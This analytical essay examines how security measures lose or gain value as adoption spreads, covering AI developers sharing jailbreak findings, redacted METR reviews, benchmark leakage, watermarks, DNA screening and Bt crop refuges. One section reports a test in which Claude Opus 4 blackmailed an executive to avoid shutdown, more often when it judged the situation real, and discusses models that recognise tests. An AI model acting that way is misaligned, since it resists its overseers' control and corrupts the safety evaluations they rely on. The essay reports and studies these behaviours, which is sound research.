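If one of ten developers keeps its findings secret while the other nine publish theirs, it has a 3% chance of missing the flaw, but that rises to 70% for each developer if all ten keep their findings secret. Secrecy becomes riskier for each developer that adopts it as more do the same because, as with package cooldowns, each relies on warnings from others.

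A private exchange between developers changes this if only those who contribute receive the findings. A secretive developer then has a 30% chance of learning of the flaw whatever the others do, so it gains a lot by joining. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the members exchange or how quickly they act on it.

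Competition may limit what developers share. Swire's follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes between secrecy that protects a company from attackers and secrecy that protects it from rivals. When a jailbreak works on several models, telling the other developers is better for security, since they are defending against the same criminals, but a company that cares mainly about its market position might prefer to let them find the flaw themselves.

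### Redactions in outside reviews

Outsiders need a company's results to judge whether its models are safe, so hiding results does harm that hiding an attack method may not. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has instead started giving a team from METR the kind of access employees have, and METR publishes its conclusions.

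Outside reviewers do find mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising a survey of how its staff used the model. METR also objected to the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, and thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate.

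In October, three METR researchers reviewed a different part of a later report, working only from its internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring, even if everything in it was true.

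Anthropic redacted much more in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where it had relied on redacted material. But to avoid helping other developers move faster, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

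This was an unusual result for an outside review. Earlier in 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The November redactions make some claims hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among the main conclusions that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. He regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, without which readers cannot check whether METR overlooked one. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been published otherwise.

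Access still revealed something the public would not have known. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published separately the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

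Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, asked Anthropic for the full report without the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that the refusal added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

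Anthropic's reason could be about safety as well as competition. The company has called for slower progress at the frontier, and publishing ways to speed up research would work against that. But a company that cared only about its lead would redact the same passages and could give the same reason, so readers can't tell from the redactions which motive matters more. Byrne's proposal avoids the question because the committee would keep the report confidential from competitors.

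When more reviewers see the evidence, errors are less likely to go unnoticed, but leaks are more likely. Suppose each reviewing organisation assigns six people, each with a 1% chance of leaking, and has a 20% chance of missing a serious error.

| Organisations that see everything | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the secret survives | 94% | 89% | 83% |
| Chance that all of them miss the error | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |

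On these figures, a second reviewer removes most of the risk of missing an error but lowers the chance of keeping the secret by five or six percentage points. The benefit is smaller if the reviewers share methods and assumptions, because they will tend to miss the same errors.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that confidential review can work yet. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accounting has settled rules. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI companies don't make standard, verifiable claims about safety, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. People can't develop those standards if they can't see the evidence behind the judgements they rely on. This is a strong objection to depending only on a few trusted reviewers. It applies less to a simple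 count, such as the number of answers in a staff survey, which a reviewer can check without new science.

### Private test questions

Testing a hosted model exposes the test questions to its developer, because every question passes through the developer's computers. The developer may promise not to keep the questions, but they could still end up in its training data by accident.

A private test therefore tends to lose value as more developers use it, because each use could leak its questions. Suppose each test of a model carries a 1% chance that the questions reach somebody's training data. If four developers each test five models a year, the questions have an 82% chance of staying private all year. With 20 developers, the chance falls to 37%.

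Leaked questions make scores misleading. A model that can solve 40% of a test's questions, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, scores 52%. In a safety test, a model might learn to refuse the dangerous requests in the test while still answering similar ones. The developer would then have a better score and no safer a model. (A model that recognises a test as a test can distort its score even if nobody has leaked the questions.)

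Researchers can measure how much value a public test has lost by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing scores. In 2024 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, did this for a well-known test of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions, though the strongest models' scores dropped little.

Test makers can also replace questions before they stop being useful. LiveBench, a public collection of tests, regularly adds questions based on recent material such as new mathematics contests. In the example with 20 developers, replacing all the questions every three months would give each set a 78% chance of staying private until it is replaced. The maker would have to write four sets a year and make them equally hard so that scores from March and September could be compared.

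Test makers can also limit what each developer sees. ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles, has one unpublished set for hosted commercial models and another for contest entries that run without internet access. In January 2025 Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath test of advanced mathematics, explained that OpenAI had paid for the questions and had access to most of them with their solutions. Epoch AI planned to hold back the solutions to about 50 questions. A developer that has the questions without the solutions can still practise on them, but must work out the answers first.

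A test maker could also give different developers different questions, so that a leak spoils only part of the test. Each score would then be less precise because it would rest on fewer questions. For a model that gets half the answers right, a score based on 400 questions has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Splitting those questions equally among four groups of developers would leave 100 for each score and double the standard error to 5 points.

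All these methods stop outsiders from checking the questions, some of which may be ambiguous or have wrong answers. Test makers can reduce this problem by publishing each set of questions once they stop using it, when a leak no longer matters. Outsiders can then look for mistakes and correct the old scores.

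## Other AI safety measures put to the same test

Private test questions lose value when models memorise the answers. Many safety tests have no answers to memorise because they measure behaviour rather than knowledge, but they can still fail if the model recognises them.

### Artificial situations that tempt a model

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models from several developers would try blackmail. It invented a company and told the models that they handled its email. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

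The adopter here is a developer that uses such a test, and its risk is the chance of releasing a model with a harmful tendency that the test missed. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *m* when it believes the situation and at a rate m₀ when it recognises a test, which happens in a share *r* of runs. The test then measures

(1 − r) · m + r · m₀.

With Opus 4's two rates, the result is 55% if the model never recognises the test, 31% if it recognises it half the time and 11% if it recognises it nine times out of ten. Rare behaviour becomes hard to find. A tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that a model does once in 100 real situations, or about 3,000 if the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those.

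These figures are based on the assumption that recognising a test changes what the model does, and the evidence for this is mixed. Opus 4 may have been more likely to call the situation a test in runs where it was going to behave well anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but not proof that the result is wrong.

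Researchers have used several methods to measure how well models recognise tests, so their figures don't form a trend. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe reading models' internal numbers scored above 70% on the same measure for all six models tested. The probe may have picked up ordinary differences in style between the two sets of prompts.

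Some models also write that they may be undergoing a test. In the 2025 system card released with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that this happened in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. In 2026 an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

None of these rates shows how much wide use contributes. A scenario that many developers use appears in papers, published transcripts and news stories on the web, where developers also collect training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that an early version of the model sometimes treated details from a fictional set-up in an earlier experiment as real, because published transcripts of that experiment had entered its training data. A canary string in the original files can't prevent this if people retell the scenario without copying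 the string.

More capable models may also recognise a test scenario they have never seen, because it seems too convenient to be real. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet often worked out exactly what an alignment test was for. Chaudhary and colleagues found that recognition grows with model size. Such recognition would weaken a test even if only one developer used it.

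To separate the two effects, a researcher could compare a famous scenario with a new one that is equally realistic, using models trained before and after the famous one came out. These recognition rates are invented:

| | Famous scenario | New scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, trained before publication | 10% | 10% |
| Newer model, trained after publication | 60% | 30% |

The newer model recognises the new scenario 20 percentage points more often than the older model, which suggests greater ability. The additional 30-point increase for the famous scenario comes from exposure. This comparison would understate the effect of wide use if models had learned from famous scenarios what tests in general look like.

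A published scenario that every developer shares is therefore probably rarity-dependent in the weak form, since it still catches models that misbehave even when they recognise it. Developers can avoid much of the lost value by writing new scenarios, and can also try to suppress a model's recognition of the test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. An outside tester would need access to the model's internals to do this.

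### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the project as a way to give defenders "a head start". From 7 April 2026, roughly 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more would join. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. By then, the first group had had access for 63 days and the newcomers for a week at most.

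The public release didn't end the advantage entirely, because Fable 5's filters kept its hacking ability close to that of an older model. But the filters can't stop other developers from building equally capable models. Security Affairs quotes a warning that many companies would soon do so.

If adoption is measured as the share of software owners with access to a model, giving access to one more owner doesn't make the others less safe as long as attackers stay out. But a developer can't give a model to everyone and still keep it from attackers. Each new organisation also adds a chance that somebody will steal its access, just as each new holder of a secret adds a chance of a leak. Defenders' head start over attackers therefore shrinks as access widens and disappears when access is universal.

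Repairs made during a head start remain useful after it ends. An attacker in June can't use a flaw that was fixed in April against anyone who has installed the fix, including people who never had access to the model. The long-run value of a head start therefore depends on how fast owners fix the flaws they find. Suppose a model quickly finds 1,000 serious flaws and the owners fix five a day. After 63 days they have fixed 315, and attackers can look for the other 685. A model that found flaws twice as fast would still leave 685, but fixing ten a day would leave 370.

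Repair does seem to be the bottleneck in open-source software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, based on Anthropic's public ledger of 2 November. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity counted 5,276 flaws. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and had reported another 4,866 to the maintainers, and it had yet to report the remaining 193. About 4% of the flaws were therefore fixed. (The article's figure of less than 0.5% compares the fixes with all 37,966 findings, most of them unpublished, and even then the share is 0.57%.)

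According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the number of fixes in Anthropic's ledger had risen by only 15 since 8 September, while findings had risen by 11,813. But the ledger is incomplete. Anthropic updates it infrequently, in batches, and Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to the company, more than twice the number it had marked as fixed.

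The ledger also covers only open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The Next Web reported that Oracle had moved from quarterly to monthly patches. Companies with paid staff may have used the head start much better than volunteers could, but outsiders cannot count their repairs.

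Some of the reported flaws may not need repair. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45. Of the 34 he had published by November, he had found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor ones, and not yet assessed the other nine. Sorting through false reports leaves maintainers less time for real ones.

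Delay matters because other people can find the same flaws. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. Garrity thinks many findings sat so long that somebody else found and fixed them first. If so, attackers could have found them too. However, some duplicates may be repeat entries from Anthropic's own searches, and by November attackers were known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws.

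Anthropic explains that researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The 63-day head start before Fable 5's release was shorter than the 90 days normally allowed for a repair. An unpatched flaw that a partner found on the first day would have become public on 6 July, almost four weeks after the release.

### Watermarks on generated content

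A watermark in an AI-generated image is a pattern that people can't see but a detector can find. Companies that run image generators add the mark, which lets others check where a picture came from. The risk for such a company is that somebody uses its generator to make a fake that passes as a photograph.

As long as few AI generators add watermarks, a forger can use one that doesn't. *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes Google's watermark, acknowledges that it can't solve the problem alone and must become part of a set of tools that all major players adopt. Legal duties to identify AI-generated content are pushing companies towards adopting them.

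Wide use also changes what people can infer from an unmarked image. Suppose that half of all images in circulation are AI-generated and that detectors never make mistakes. If half of the generated images carry a mark, an unmarked image still has a one in three chance of being generated. If 99% carry a mark, the chance is about 1%, and people can reasonably trust unmarked images. As watermarks spread, forgers therefore gain more by removing the mark from a fake so that people trust it, or by putting a false mark on a real photograph to discredit it.

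Image watermarks can be easy to remove. Adding one means changing the image in a way that a detector picks up but people don't notice, and removing it means making a similarly small change that stops the detector from responding. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) shows that an attacker can therefore erase a watermark just by running the image through another watermarking program, so every such program that becomes freely available is a possible removal tool. Attackers also do better when they know which method made the watermark, even without its secret key, which is a drawback if the whole industry settles on one or two methods.

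*MarkNull* (2026) tested watermark removal on 20 images carrying Google's SynthID watermark, using Gemini to check whether the mark remained. The watermark withstood one kind of attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. Twenty images are enough to show that a widely used watermark can be removed, but too few to estimate how reliably it can be done.

Journalists and the public need watermark detectors to check images, but a forger can use the same detectors to test small changes until the watermark disappears. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proposes a watermark designed to resist attackers who can query its detector. If such designs work in practice, companies could open their detectors to everyone and lose less security.

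An invented example combines these effects. Of 1,000 forgers who each make one fake, 200 are willing to run a removal tool. One company's generator makes a tenth of the fakes, so 100 of its images pass as real before anyone uses watermarks. If it alone adds marks, all its forgers switch to other generators and the total stays at 1,000. If every generator adds marks, detectors catch 800 fakes, and 20 of the 200 that pass come from this company. That is more than the 0 it had when it alone used watermarks, but well below the original 100, and total harm has fallen by 80%. On these figures, watermarks are rarity-dependent in the weak form, but universal use is still the best outcome for the public.

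The mark is unlikely to become truly universal, because anyone who runs a downloadable image model can delete the part that adds it. If all the forgers found such a model easy to use, the total would go back to 1,000.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer supplies. Screening an order means checking whether the sequence resembles part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Governments have become more interested in screening because AI tools can help people design or work with pathogens, and a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it.

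A DNA supplier that screens is less likely to sell dangerous DNA, but its screening gives almost no protection, to itself or anyone else, from a pathogen made with another company's DNA. Screening therefore does little to reduce an adopter's risk at first, and becomes more valuable as other suppliers join.

Estimates of screening coverage differ greatly. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 suppliers. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, estimates that members of a voluntary screening consortium hold about 80% of the market. These figures can both be right, because a few large companies sell most of the DNA. But an attacker can choose a supplier that doesn't screen, so the many small firms matter more than their sales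 suggest.

Screening can also fail. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members, sent a fictitious organisation fragments of the 1918 influenza virus that together would have been enough to reconstruct it. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) notes that people disputed the test's methods, but adds that unpublished studies also found screening inadequate.

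### Whether one careless supplier undoes the rest

IFP's contributors, who work for a funder of DNA-security projects, argue that screening DNA orders is still useful even if one supplier is careless. They compare screening to Lojack, a hidden car transmitter, because an attacker who doesn't know which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order. In their model, screening achieves little at low coverage, improves rapidly above 50–60% and gives substantial protection at 80%.

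The comparison with Lojack is imperfect. The transmitter mainly threatened professionals who stole many cars, while someone planning a biological attack may need only one successful purchase. Secrecy about who screens still helps if most suppliers do it and a refused order has consequences. Suppose a share *s* of suppliers screen, each catches a share *e* of dangerous orders, and a caught order leads to arrest with probability *q*. An attacker who picks suppliers at random and keeps trying until he succeeds or the police arrest him gets the DNA with probability

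(1 − se) / (1 − se + seq).

The table assumes that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders.

| Share of suppliers that screen | 10% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's success if he knows who doesn't screen, half of caught orders lead to arrest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| Attacker's success if he doesn't know, half lead to arrest | 95% | 71% | 44% | 18% |
| Attacker's success if he doesn't know, a tenth lead to arrest | 99% | 92% | 80% | 53% |

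A careless supplier undoes nearly all the benefit if attackers can identify it. Otherwise, 80% coverage helps a great deal if the police follow up refusals, but only a little if they don't. In the toy model, as in IFP's, early gains are small. When half of caught orders lead to arrest, raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the attacker's chance of success by five percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers it by twelve.

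Suppliers have little reason to close the gap voluntarily. Zakaria and colleagues point out that suppliers that skip screening can charge less and deliver faster, so they may attract customers from those that screen. Cheaper checks would reduce that advantage. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer.

### What the law requires so far

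NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a US policy, adopted on 5 November 2026, that requires people who receive federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

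It doesn't bind privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for DNA synthesis, and NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and cover every supplier. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* also calls for suppliers to keep records, so that investigators can trace an order that passed screening.

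*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other gaps that American experts see in the policy. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it covers new benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the laboratory, but not the many already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the federal agency in charge will have enough money to enforce it.

Certification could also weaken the uncertainty that IFP's argument depends on. Buyers need to know which suppliers qualify, and an attacker can use the same information to avoid them. For this reason, IFP warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. A law covering all suppliers in a country would reduce the problem, because an attacker could no longer assume that an uncertified company there didn't screen.

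Other countries have less in force. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) describe voluntary guidance in Britain, a stalled bill in New Zealand and a proposed European Union law with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. They expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. China has no national requirement, although some of its largest suppliers screen voluntarily.

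Foreign suppliers may still adopt screening to keep American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules for the whole market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. IFP mentions a German supplier that bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. IFP estimates that the United States, China and the EU together have about 70% of the suppliers of gene-length DNA, so mandates in all three would bring coverage close to its 80% target.

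### The four measures side by side

| Measure and adopter | Adopter's risk at low adoption | Adopter's risk at full adoption | Mechanism | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published test scenario shared by AI developers | Reduced, since few models have met it | Higher again, but still below the risk without a test | Published scenarios enter training data | Good that models recognise tests; weak on the effect of wide use |
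| Early access to a powerful model for software owners | Reduced, since owners can repair flaws first | Head start gone, but completed repairs still protect | Universal access includes attackers | Good that many open-source repairs are outstanding; weak on partners' own software |
| Watermarks for companies that run image generators | Very low, since forgers use other generators | Higher, but below the original risk | Displacement, then removal of marks | Moderate that removal works; none on how it changes with adoption |
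| Screening for suppliers of synthetic DNA | Almost unchanged, since attackers buy elsewhere | Much lower if screening works | Each supplier that joins closes a gap for everyone | Moderate that gaps exist; the benefit of wider coverage rests on models |

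## How defenders can plan for widespread adoption

A security team with a limited budget should pay first for measures that work no matter how many people use them, such as installing security fixes, deleting unused keys and giving each account only the permissions it needs. Recent attacks support this order. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more attacks by people using AI agents since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. The agency wrote in November that good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

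This is a judgement rather than a count, and it can't cover attacks that nobody noticed. The NCSC also warns that the attacking agents, which are now easy to detect, may become stealthier. But an agent can now find a forgotten key in minutes, even one that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Deleting that key protects its owner whatever other organisations do.

### Five steps before a defence becomes common

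For a defence that may depend on being uncommon, a security team, an AI developer or a standards body can take five steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that protects adopters.
2. Estimate an adopter's risk at full adoption, by testing the defence against an attacker who knows that everybody has it.
3. Replace what non-adopters were supplying free of charge.
4. Vary what attackers could learn, so that beating one deployment doesn't beat the others.
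5. Choose a measurable sign of decline and a date for review.

The mechanism determines how to run the test and what to replace.

| What protects adopters now | How to imitate full adoption in a test | What could replace the lost protection |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers prefer easier targets | Offer the testers no easier target | Measures that make attacks fail or cost more |
| The defence isn't worth breaking | Give testers a copy and pay them to spend months on it | Details that differ between deployments |
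| Other people meet the threat first | Ignore all warnings from ordinary users | Paid scanning and test installations |
| Attackers don't expect it | Describe the defence to the testers beforehand | Decoys that differ from one another |

Most security tests measure risk at the current level of adoption, with testers who have a few days. A small number of attempts also leaves the result uncertain. If testers fail in all 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

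A test can't show how many attacks will come. If a defence only diverts attackers to other targets, defenders should assume that universal adoption will bring back every attack it used to divert. They can then compare an adopter's risk at full adoption with the risk before anyone had the defence.

People who haven't adopted a defence help those who have, by giving early warning of attacks and by being easier targets. As adoption spreads, defenders need other sources of both. A team can buy warnings from scanning companies, or install new software first on test machines that hold nothing worth stealing. Holding new uploads in a queue gives scanners time to check them once for everyone. Decoys can partly replace the easier targets, but only more victims could replace the rest.

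### Defences that keep changing

A moving-target defence changes details that attackers rely on, such as the routes that data takes through a network. When each deployment picks these details at random, they serve as the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle, so everyone can safely use the same published design.

Most computers and phones already have one such defence, which loads parts of each program at random positions in memory so that attackers can't predict where they are. Early versions had too few possible positions. In 2004, Hovav Shacham and colleagues at Stanford attacked a web server with 65,536 possible positions and broke in after 216 seconds on average.

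Moving the program more often would hardly have helped. An attacker guessing a fixed position needs about 32,768 attempts on average. If the position changes after every guess, he needs 65,536, so moving it constantly only doubles the work. Newer computers have far more possible positions, though attackers can sometimes make a program leak the right one.

Frequent changes help more against an attack with several stages, because what the attacker learns in one stage may be out of date by the next. *MTD-Playground* (2026) tested random route changes on a small model of a company network. Rapid changes cut attackers' success rate to 4–20% and lengthened their attacks to 160–311 seconds. Shorter intervals between changes consistently worked best.

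However, an AI agent can try again. If each attempt takes 311 seconds and has an independent 4% chance of success, the agent has an even chance of getting in within 17 attempts, or about an hour and a half. The defence therefore also needs an alarm that locks out repeat attackers.

A defender's changes to a system can form a pattern. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) considers attackers who feed false measurements into a control system and learn from its past responses. It compares a defender who always picks the highest-scoring change with one who picks at random from the workable changes. The results suggest that more varied changes leave attackers fewer patterns to reuse. However, a random choice often misses the change that scores best at the time.

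Both experiments took place in test environments, so they can't show how long such defences last against real intruders. They do suggest varying whatever the attack depends on and the defender can easily change. If a honeypot's owner changes only its network address, attackers can still recognise its software from its replies. Changing a jailbreak filter's threshold does little if attackers can disguise a request in a way the filter can't read at all. A filter that fails independently of the first would help more.

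### Crops that need unprotected neighbours

Since the 1990s, farmers have been planning for a popular defence to lose its effectiveness. Bt corn and cotton contain genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and produce proteins that kill certain caterpillars and beetles. If Bt plants filled every field, only resistant insects would survive to breed. The US Environmental Protection Agency therefore requires most growers to keep a refuge, an area of plants without the toxin where ordinary insects can live. The agency explains the rules in *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants*.

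An invented example shows why this works. Suppose that 100 million insects live in an area, that one in 1,000 copies of a gene confers resistance, and that an insect needs two such copies to survive on Bt plants. About 100 insects have two. If every plant is Bt, only those 100 survive to mate, and all their offspring are resistant. If a fifth of the insects live in a refuge, about 80 resistant insects emerge from the Bt fields and 20 million insects from the refuge. Nearly every resistant insect then mates with an ordinary one, and Bt plants kill their offspring, which have only one copy. The share of resistant copies rises from 0.1% to 0.1004%.

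According to *Western corn rootworm abundance, injury to corn, and resistance to Cry3Bb1*, refuges work best when the plants produce enough toxin to kill insects with one copy of a resistance gene, resistance is rare at the start, and resistant insects do worse than others where there is no toxin.

If corn has a single toxin against caterpillars, the refuge must equal 20% of the crop in the Corn Belt and 50% in cotton-growing regions, where one pest feeds on both crops. If the corn has two or more toxins against the same pest, the figures fall to 5% and 20%. The refuge must lie within half a mile so that the insects can meet. Companies that sell the seed must check for resistance every year and limit its spread when they find it.

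#### Compliance

*How to Save Bt* (Unglesbee, 2020) cites industry surveys in which 11% to 46% of corn growers failed to plant the required refuge, a block of ordinary corn, from 2011 to 2016. The EPA leaves inspection to the seed companies, which sell less Bt seed if they cut off a customer. A grower gets a warning after the first offence and can lose access to a company's Bt seed after offending two years in a row.

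In a 2026 article, Dominic Reisig and Katherine Dentzman argue that regulators have focused too much on growers, who are only part of the problem. North Carolina State University's *How social science helps keep bugs off corn* (2026) summarises the other causes: too little high-yielding seed without Bt, weak enforcement, and sellers with little reason to promote refuges. Reisig welcomes an EPA proposal to make growers buy refuge seed along with Bt seed, but thinks it still puts too much of the burden on growers.

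Seed companies can also mix refuge seed into the bag so that farmers can't forget to plant it. But this can speed up resistance in pests that eat the ears of corn, because pollen carries the Bt trait to the refuge plants and leaves few ears free of toxin.

Some growers plant more Bt corn than is in their own interest. In *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt*, Beckwith reports that Ziwei Ye and colleagues studied ten American states and estimated that planting too much corn with rootworm toxins had cost farmers $1.6 billion. In places with few rootworms, farmers were paying for protection they hardly needed. Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers' profits* (2025) quotes one of the researchers suggesting that reminding farmers to compare their own costs and benefits might help keep the toxin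 effective.

#### Results in three countries

Farmers have grown Bt cotton under very different rules, and *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares the outcomes for the pink bollworm, a caterpillar that eats cotton seeds.

| Place | Cotton without Bt | Effect on the pest |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Over 25% of the area each year from 1996 to 2005; most growers obeyed the rules | Bt cotton kept working, and a later campaign with sterile moths helped wipe out the pest |
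| Yangtze valley, China | No refuge rule; 13% of the area from 2007 to 2009, then more through mixed seed | Resistance rose slightly by 2010, then fell again |
| India | Rules required 20%, but growers failed to comply; 6% of the area in 2019 | Resistance to one toxin in three states by 2010, and widespread resistance to the two-toxin cotton by 2015 |

The recovery in China was an accident. Farmers switched to hybrid seed because it was cheaper and yielded more, and about a quarter of the resulting plants happened to lack the toxin. This created a refuge without inspectors having to enforce one.

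Fabrick and colleagues found that resistance involved the same genes in all three countries, so they attribute the different outcomes to how people managed the crop. The countries also differ in other ways, and three cases are too few to isolate the effect of refuges, but the reversal in China is hard to explain without them. Elsewhere, refuges have only delayed resistance. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* reports that cases in which resistance made a Bt crop less effective rose from three in 2005 to 26 by 2020. Tabashnik and Carriere (2025), in *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids*, count at least 31.

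The farming rules also offer a model for step five. Companies used to report resistance only after long laboratory tests, when it could already have spread across a region. As Unglesbee explains, EPA proposed in 2020 that they report as soon as insects damaged 6% of certain cotton or 10% of the ears of certain corn, and start responding while the tests continued. Kansas State University's *EPA proposes changes to address Bt resistance in corn ear pests* describes a 2021 revision that includes special plots in high-risk areas to reveal damage early. An AI company could likewise agree in advance to act after a given number of bypasses, even if nobody yet knows their cause.

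### How attackers differ from insects

Refuges, which are areas planted with crops that lack the pest defence, slow the spread of resistance because resistant insects mate with susceptible ones and often have susceptible offspring. Criminals who can bypass an AI filter don't lose that knowledge by meeting criminals who can't, and may well teach them. If a fifth of AI services went without filters, the bypass would work just as well on the rest.

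Attackers would also look for the unprotected fifth and concentrate on it, whereas an insect in a refuge just happens to live there. Attackers can study a defence before it is deployed. They can also keep an old bypass for years without any disadvantage, but resistance often puts an insect at a disadvantage when the toxin is absent. People can copy a new bypass to any number of AI agents at once, while resistance takes generations to spread among insects.

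While easy targets remain, attackers have less reason to adapt to a defence, as happened with greylisting. But relying on that delay would mean leaving some people to become victims, and AI is making the delay shorter.

The practice of using several toxins carries over better to AI security, but EPA proposed to withdraw some two-toxin crops because resistance to one toxin had left the crops depending on the other. A company with two filters is in the same position once attackers can get past one of them, and the company may not notice while the other still blocks their requests.

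### Who may fairly go without protection

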